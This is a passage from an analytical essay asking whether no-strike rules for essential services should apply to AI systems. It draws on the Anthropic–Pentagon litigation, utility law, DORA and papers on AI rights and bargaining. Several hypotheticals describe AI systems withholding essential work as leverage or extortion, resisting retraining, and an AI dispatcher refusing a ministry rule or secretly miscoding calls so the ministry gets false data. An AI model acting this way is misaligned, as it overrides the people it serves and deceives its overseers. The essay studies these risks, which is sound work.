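In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the 2010 law was aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. The record also contained no sign that the department had considered milder measures. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's order barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin called the order a "secondary boycott", labour law's term for pressuring an opponent through the firms that deal with it.

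The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law much more broadly. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to grant. Under that reading, a supplier can meet the law's definition without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

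Strike rules often depend only on effects too, but a test based on effects cannot distinguish a conscientious refusal from an attempt to extract a concession. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law used against Anthropic covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

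The rulings conflict on a question of fact, the government's motive, but their readings of the two laws are compatible. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. So in early December 2026 the designation under the 2010 law has no force, but the one under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the department's systems.

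### Can a supplier be both indispensable and a threat?

Anthropic argued that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the supply-chain label implied that it was a danger. Lin agreed and pointed out that the government had since discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, in sensitive areas.

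The objection is strong if the danger is sabotage. Nobody who expected a supplier to sabotage its software would keep using it for six months or compel the supplier to deliver more. The department's account of the danger also changed. Michael first wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, partly because one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. After Anthropic showed that it could not access models already in use, the government's lawyers argued instead that it might tamper with future versions.

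If the danger is dependence, however, there is no contradiction, because a supplier gains leverage by being indispensable. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the military could not use AI systems "trapped in amber", so it would need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how to train them. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

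The department may not have been very dependent on Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, and its offer to help with a handover would have made it easier for the department to manage without Anthropic. Strikers, by contrast, gain when their replacements struggle. Anthropic wanted to keep the contract, but it was not threatening to stop its existing work unless it got something more.

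At the hearing in May, the D.C. Circuit judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a fair worry, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models, so replacing Anthropic with another developer would leave the military with the same problem.

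Dependence is a good reason to change suppliers, and Lin accepted that the department was free to do so. The D.C. Circuit also had a practical reason to include contractors' work for the department, since checking each use of Claude separately would have been slow and uncertain. Dependence does not explain why the housing finance agency also had to stop using Claude.

### The utility's duty to serve

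Much older law deals with businesses that people cannot do without. English common law required innkeepers and ferrymen to serve any traveller who could pay a reasonable price. American electricity, gas and water companies now have a similar duty to serve. They usually have to supply everyone in their area on published terms and build enough capacity to meet demand.

Companies that provide essential services also need permission to stop. Under the US Natural Gas Act, an interstate pipeline company cannot abandon a service until the federal regulator has held a hearing and found either that the gas is running out or that the "public convenience or necessity" permits the company to stop.

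In return, a utility usually gets a protected territory and prices that cover its costs. The US Supreme Court held in *Hope Natural Gas* (1944) that investors should earn about as much as they would from businesses with similar risks, and enough for the company to attract capital. Regulated prices also protect customers, because a company that could not withdraw service but could charge anything would still have enormous leverage. In setting prices, the regulator does much the same job as an arbitrator in a pay dispute.

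The duty has limits. A utility can disconnect customers who do not pay, usually after a warning, and can refuse to connect dangerous wiring. A state also cannot force a company to run a loss-making business indefinitely. In 1920 the Supreme Court held that Louisiana could not make a lumber company keep operating a railway at a loss.

Governments can also order a supplier to keep operating in an emergency. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before its owner planned to close it. The order lasted 90 days, and the department has renewed it more than once. Federal regulators let the owner recover its costs from electricity customers across the region. Michigan's attorney general challenged the order in court, arguing that there was no real emergency. As with Canada's orders to end strikes, much depends on who decides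 that a service is too important to stop.

American AI developers have no general duty of this kind and can mostly choose their customers, prices and terms. Anyone imposing such a duty would first have to define the service. A kilowatt-hour is the same from one year to the next, but developers replace their models every few months. A duty to keep an old model running would protect a hospital from losing it suddenly, though the model would gradually fall behind newer ones. The hospital would benefit more from a duty to supply each new model, but that would oblige the developer to release even models it considered unsafe.

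Regulators would also find it hard to set prices. They can add up the cost of pipes and wires that last for decades, but most of the cost of a model may be research that also benefits later models.

A duty to serve would not automatically have given the Pentagon what it wanted. A regulator would have had to decide whether Anthropic's two restrictions were reasonable conditions, like a rule against dangerous wiring, or an improper refusal of lawful business. That would at least have taken the decision away from both the company and its customer. But because the customer was the government, the regulator would have needed real independence from it.

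### Exit plans for critical technology

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare for the possibility that a technology supplier will fail or leave. A bank that relies on a supplier for a critical function must have a documented exit plan and test it. The contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the bank moves to another supplier or takes over the work itself. The bank must also be able to recover its data if the supplier goes bankrupt.

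The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) puts technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on under direct European oversight. How easily firms could replace a supplier helps determine whether it is overseen. The overseers can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. A supplier that obstructs them can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A supplier can refuse to follow the recommendations, but it must explain why. As a last resort, national authorities can make firms suspend or end their use of the supplier.

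The first list of these critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud business, the overseers can therefore inspect that business directly, but not Anthropic, which develops Claude.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers in every industry some of the same protection. A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It must then help with the move and keep the service going, normally for up to 30 days, or up to seven months if a quick move is technically unfeasible.

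These rules make it easier for customers to move their data to another provider, but they cannot take the model with them. A hospital that switches from Claude to GPT has to check again how the system handles patient records, and may find that the new model refuses different requests. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. DORA would have required a bank to plan for such a move before any dispute began.

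An exit plan works only if another supplier can take over, just as the FAA's 1981 strike plan depended on supervisors to fill in. If every bank plans to switch to the same supplier, that supplier may not have enough computing capacity for all of them at once.

### How these laws differ from a strike ban

| | Strike ban in an essential service | Utility's duty to serve | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Workers and their unions | The company | Financial firms, and suppliers through their contracts |
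| What is owed in return | Impartial conciliation and arbitration | Prices that allow a fair return, usually with a protected territory | The contract price |
| Who may end the service | The employer or the government; each worker may usually resign | The company, with the regulator's permission | Either side under the contract, after a transition; authorities as a last resort |

Strike law usually leaves workers free to resign, which is safe when they leave one at a time. If a company is the only supplier of an AI system, its departure would be more like a whole workforce leaving at once, as when South Korea's trainee doctors resigned en masse. Banning the company from striking would therefore achieve little if it could still stop supplying the system altogether.

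The law should therefore require more of a supplier that is harder for customers to replace. If several companies offer similar systems, a transition period and a tested exit plan may be enough, and the supplier gives up so little that it needs no compensation beyond its normal price. If there is only one supplier, a rule like the duty to serve protects customers better but gives the supplier a much stronger claim to a guaranteed return. A useful side effect is that developers might avoid becoming indispensable in order to escape the duty.

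Neither kind of law offers much protection when a government orders a service to stop. Anthropic could challenge its own government in court, although its two cases have so far had different outcomes. A European hospital that lost an American AI system because of an order from Washington would be in a weaker position. Its contract might promise months of continued service, but the supplier could hardly provide it if the US government had forbidden it. The hospital would need a substitute outside that government's reach.

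## Does the case for no-strike rules carry over to AI?

The rules for essential workers suggest an argument about AI systems:

1. Anyone who can withhold an essential service has leverage over people who cannot do without it.
2. Where lives are at stake, society may take away the option to withhold.
3. Society must do this narrowly and give something in return.
4. Some AI systems are in a position to withhold essential services.
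5. Society may therefore take the option away from them, on similar terms.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published it in full. Writers on strikes and AI have mostly discussed employers using AI to replace strikers. According to OnLabor's *From Pinkertons to Tech Bros*, American employers can refuse to take strikers back once they have hired other people to do the work, but it is unclear how a court would treat replacement by a bot. A hospital that uses an AI system to get through a strike may later have nobody left to take over if the system withholds help. The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association condemns strike-breaking in services that are not essential, but that objection would not protect staff in hospitals and power grids, where dependence on AI would be most dangerous.

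### Leverage without lost wages

Striking ambulance crews lose pay every day, which limits how long they can hold out. An AI system doesn't depend on wages, so if it wanted something, it could wait indefinitely, and in the bargaining model the more patient side gets the larger share. It might also make more believable threats. A union leader who announces an indefinite strike may be bluffing, but if a program is set to stop a city's water pumps at noon unless a payment arrives, the city can read the code and confirm that it will. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI systems able to bind themselves in this way could help people who distrust each other to cooperate, but could also be useful for extortion and brinkmanship.

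*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) classes today's AI systems as "low-power" because people can switch them off at once. But an off-switch only protects people from a system that is doing something harmful. It doesn't help against one that refuses to work, because switching it off also leaves the work undone.

It is less obvious that an AI system could want a concession. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining theory does not require the system to have an inner life. The theory applies if the system acts as though it pursues goals and each side can make the other better or worse off, even if they never negotiate openly. If the system is only a tool, the bargaining party is whoever controls it, so withholding an essential service gives somebody leverage in either case.

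### Deterring a model or training it

Strike bans rely on fear of dismissal, fines and prison, but an AI model has no job, savings or liberty to lose. Salib and Goldstein give another reason threats might fail. AI companies already want to switch off or retrain any model whose goals differ from theirs. A model with such goals would expect this even if it behaved well, so threatening to do the same if it misbehaved would not deter it.

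*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a more hopeful view of penalties. It describes a hypothetical AI system that cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. The system will steal the zinc unless people can punish theft, and their threat to punish is believable only if punishing leaves them better off than putting up with the theft. If the threat is believable, even a system with no concern for people will buy its zinc and obey the law.

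Essential services seldom meet this condition. The obvious way to punish an ambulance dispatch system for stopping work is to shut it down, which doesn't help the people calling. As in the postal and air traffic strikes, penalties would work only where substitutes were ready.

Unlike employers, developers can try to change the goals of the system they rely on. If training reliably kept a model from using its position as leverage, no ban would be needed. If the training failed badly enough, a ban might fail too. A legal ban on the model itself would therefore matter mainly for a system that had goals of its own but still responded to penalties. In most cases it makes more sense to put the duty on the developer, which has money to lose and can test the model before a hospital relies on it.

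Salib and Goldstein mention a 2025 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI agents to want to follow the law. They would go further and let people sue AI systems, so a system that broke the law could lose money or freedoms. But whoever controls the training can reverse it, and a court cannot fine a system that owns nothing.

Mohseni describes a sanction that does not depend on fear. Developers can retire misbehaving versions of a model, and customers can abandon them, so that better-behaved versions spread instead. Dog breeders similarly select for behaviour without the dogs needing to understand it. But this fails if a bad version hides its behaviour. It also fails if customers cannot leave, which is precisely when a system gains leverage.

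Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies of an AI system that have identical goals and can coordinate are a single decision-maker. If so, a model's decision to stop working could close every hospital that uses it, whereas one nurse can leave without doing harm. This is a reason to give a widely used model less freedom to stop than a person in the same job, or to prevent any one model from becoming so widely used.

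Danger to life justifies forbidding a model only to stop work without warning or to refuse work until it gets a concession. Forbidding every refusal would go too far, because a model that could refuse nothing would serve whoever controlled it.

### Do people owe an AI system anything in return?

Workers who lose the right to strike lose a means of protecting their pay, health and free time. An AI system may have no such interests to protect. Salib and Goldstein explain why this is hard to settle. Some philosophers think that anything conscious matters morally, while others also require an ability to feel pleasure or pain. Others think a being is well off to the extent that it achieves its goals, so some AI systems might be well or badly off even if they feel nothing. Scientists also disagree about what produces consciousness. Some attribute it to the flow of information in the mind, others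 to quantum effects in the brain or the relationship between a body and its surroundings, and some theorists think it is an illusion. A legislature would probably have to wait decades for agreement on these questions.

One could still ask what an AI system would lose under a ban on withholding help if it did have interests. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) observes that people can take an AI system offline temporarily without permanently harming it, which is not true of a person. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law on balancing rights and on fair procedure would let people keep an off-switch even for AI systems that had legal rights.

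These arguments give much less support to a no-strike rule, which requires a system to keep running. Human rights law also restricts forced work more tightly than detention. A state can imprison someone after a fair trial, but it can compel an ordinary citizen to work only in narrow cases such as emergencies. If AI systems ever had rights like those of people, a rule that they must never stop working would be harder to justify than an off-switch.

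The case for compensating an AI system as a matter of justice is currently weak, because nobody has identified a loss that a payment or a guarantee would make up for. The case for keeping the ban narrow is stronger, because a narrow ban also protects the people who might need the system to refuse an order.

### Bargains as a safety measure

Salib and Goldstein think people should offer AI systems something, even if the systems have no feelings, because doing so would make people safer. They have in mind future systems with roughly human abilities and some goals that people do not share. In their model, people and AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down or retraining it.

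| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000. If neither had attacked, each would have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise not to delete the AI can sometimes prevent the conflict. Suppose people go on exploiting the AI but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight back and get 1,000, and people would rather keep this arrangement than leave the AI alone and get 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could give both the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. People would also be tempted to break the promise later, since treating the AI well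 reduces what they get. A no-strike bargain that promised an AI dispatcher only that it would not be deleted would have the same weaknesses.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI system might, for example, invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power. In their model, each deal is worth 3 points to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking. They also point to human examples, such as Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past, which have less conflict between the two groups today. But those traders were far more alike in power than people and advanced AI might be.

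The calculation leaves out impatience. If impatience is mild, it only means that more deals are needed, which Salib and Goldstein say is generally the case. But if each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000 points, and trade never becomes as good as attacking. For trade to win in this example, the discount has to stay below 0.06% per deal. An AI system that expects its developer to retrain it next year would have little reason to value deals after that.

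This proposal also conflicts more directly with no-strike rules. A right to make contracts includes a right to turn them down, so an AI dispatcher would gain the option that a no-strike rule takes away. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on buying weapons or political influence. A duty to give notice before leaving an essential service would fit easily among them. It would also be easier to enforce than a strike ban on today's systems, because a system with its own money could pay damages. Guive Assadi similarly argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems with property would have a stake in the legal system and more to lose by overthrowing it.

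*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI system should have the right to own the computing power it needs and its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and that nobody should be able to take them away. A hospital might then be unable to retrain its own AI system without the system's consent. This might make the system feel secure, if it can feel anything, but would greatly increase its leverage over the hospital.

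### Why trade may stop protecting people

Mohseni argues that trade cannot replace alignment, the match between an AI system's goals and what people want. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks broke down, which can be less than it had before the two sides met. In the ambulance example, suppose the city's human dispatchers provided a service worth 40 points to the city. The city replaces them with an AI system, and once they are gone, a breakdown in talks would leave the city with −60 points. The bargaining formula then gives the city 20 points. The city accepts because a breakdown would be far worse, even though it was better off with the dispatchers.

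Mohseni's model of the whole economy shows when trade stops protecting people from an AI that does not care about them. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. People then need only a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. Maintaining the human workforce and infrastructure that AI relies on may take more, say 30%. If AI hands over that much, it keeps 70% of the resources and uses them at full efficiency. If it could work at 70% efficiency or more with no human help, it would do at least as well by keeping everything. So trade can benefit both sides only while

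**AI's efficiency without people < 1 − the share people must receive**

where the share people must receive is the larger of the two amounts, here 30%. Once AI can do without people entirely, they keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them or if they could do it serious damage in a conflict. In this example the damage would have to exceed a tenth of the AI's output. Mohseni expects such threats to shrink as AI becomes more capable.

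Mohseni acknowledges that this expectation is an assumption. AI may go on needing people if new jobs for them keep appearing, a possibility Salib and Goldstein emphasize. Their example is a lawyer who could do her own taxes in half an hour but would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the work better itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that this reasoning fails if AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy, and that their proposal does not cover systems powerful enough to defeat humanity with little loss to themselves. They disagree with Mohseni mainly about how long people will remain useful.

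There is some historical support for the pessimists. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, raises the example of British settlers in Tasmania, who took nearly all the island's land and had little need for the people living there. But Mohseni notes Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

For essential services, the near future matters more than this long-term dispute. AI systems still depend on people for electricity, chips and maintenance, so a deal that gives them something in exchange for reliable service could work for now. But anything people offer will become less attractive to an AI that learns to supply it for itself.

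### How dependent people will become

The argument also depends on there being AI systems that people cannot do without, which is still mostly a forecast. Such a system is hard to find today. In 2026, some US agencies dropped Claude within about a week, and the military gave itself six months to stop using it.

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the best-known forecast of this kind, which they called "gradual disempowerment". As Mohseni summarises it, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and automation would remove that reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how dependence on AI could reinforce itself. Once competitors work at the speed of AI, a company needs more AI to keep up, and its staff gradually lose the skills to take back control. This can happen without anyone intending it, because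 each step saves time or money.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In their scenario each change reinforces the next, whereas people usually notice what is happening to them, organise and sometimes reverse it. Hospital staff, for example, could strike against an AI system that would replace them. But the law is most likely to forbid such strikes in essential services, so a no-strike rule for people could make it easier for a hospital to become dependent on AI. Arbitration might instead slow the process, because arbitrators are reluctant to change staffing rules.

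*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different criticism. It rates such an outcome about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be very good. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the scenario replied, with some uncertainty, that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, they might still fail to solve problems that require them to act together. Standby staffing is a small example of such a problem. Each hospital in a region can save money by relying on its neighbours for cover, but if they all do this, none will have standby staff.

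There is a case for restricting AI systems if even one region's ambulances cannot run without one model, whether or not society as a whole has lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests testing whether people could still reverse the arrangement in practice, regardless of their formal right to do so.

### A dispute over ambulances

Suppose a country has 50 ambulance dispatch centres, each taking 100 emergency calls a day, and 30 of them use the same AI model to decide which ambulance goes where. To free more ambulances for heart attacks, the health ministry wants older people who have fallen to wait longer unless the caller reports a loss of consciousness. The model objects that some of these people will be bleeding inside the skull but seem well at first.

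If the model stopped work, the other 20 centres would have to take two and a half times their usual number of calls, which they could not do. If it ran only ten centres, the other 40 would each have to take a quarter more, which they might manage for a few days. Although the model runs 30 centres, its objection is a single opinion, and is much weaker evidence against the rule than objections from 30 human managers who had reached the same view separately would be.

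Suppose the new rule would cause three more deaths a week across the model's 30 centres if the model is right, and prevent three a week if it is wrong. The table shows the average number of extra deaths in those centres over ten weeks, compared with using the better rule from the start.

| Arrangement | Who is most at risk | Who holds leverage | If the model is right | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
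| Free refusal | All callers, if the ministry resists and the model stops | The model | 0 | 30 |
| Total ban on refusing | Older people who fall | The ministry | 30 | 0 |
| Ban with independent review | Older people who fall, mainly until the panel rules | Neither side for long | 11 | 5 |
| Refusal after notice and handover | Older people who fall, and all callers after the handover | The ministry | 36 | 6 |

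If the model is free to refuse, the ministry has nothing to replace it with and gives in, so the old rule stays even if the model is mistaken. The model could instead refuse only the new rule and keep sending ambulances under the old one. This would leave nobody without an ambulance, but the ministry still could not introduce its policy in most of the country. Voters could not remove the model for this, as they could a minister who insisted on a bad rule.

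A total ban makes everything depend on the ministry's judgment. The model would also have to obey an order to send no ambulances to a district where people were protesting. It might still get around the ban by recording more callers as having lost consciousness, which would secretly defeat the new rule and give the ministry false data about the rule's effects.

The figures for independent review assume that a panel takes two weeks to decide, that the new rule applies in the meantime, and that the panel is wrong one time in five. If the model is right, six people die before the ruling, and there is a one-in-five chance of another 24 deaths afterwards. On these figures, review leads to fewer deaths than a total ban if the model is right in more than a fifth of its disputes, and fewer than free refusal unless the model is right in more than 70% of them. Nobody can know in advance how often a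 new model will be right, which is a good reason to begin with review. The panel's decisions would gradually establish the model's record.

The panel would have to be quick. New York's police arbitrations averaged 790 days in the early 2000s, and at that pace about 340 people would die before the panel ruled in the model's favour. Keeping the old rule until the panel decided would protect people who fall, but it would let the model delay any policy by objecting to it.

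If the ministry first tried the rule in the 20 centres that do not use the model, the effect there would be only about two deaths a week. If those centres normally see 100 deaths a week, detecting the change reliably would take nearly four years. The panel would do better to go through individual calls that the new rule had moved down the queue and find out what happened to the patients.

Unlike an arbitrator in a pay dispute, this panel only has to decide whether a rule will kill people, which it could do without knowing whether the model wants anything. The hearing would be worth holding for the patients' sake, even if the model's moral status were still uncertain.

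In the table, notice and handover surprisingly leads to more deaths than a total ban, whether the model is right or wrong, unless the ministry changes its mind during the four-week notice period. The model applies the new rule for those four weeks while the ministry recruits dispatchers, who then apply it themselves. The dispatchers are slower than the model, and the delay is assumed to cause one extra death a week.

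The benefits are separate from this dispute. The centres would again have people who could send ambulances if the model broke down or its supplier withdrew it, and the model could not use a sudden stoppage as a threat. The dispatchers could also refuse an order that no decent person would carry out. A country could combine the two arrangements, with a panel to judge the model's objection and a handover if the model lost and still refused.
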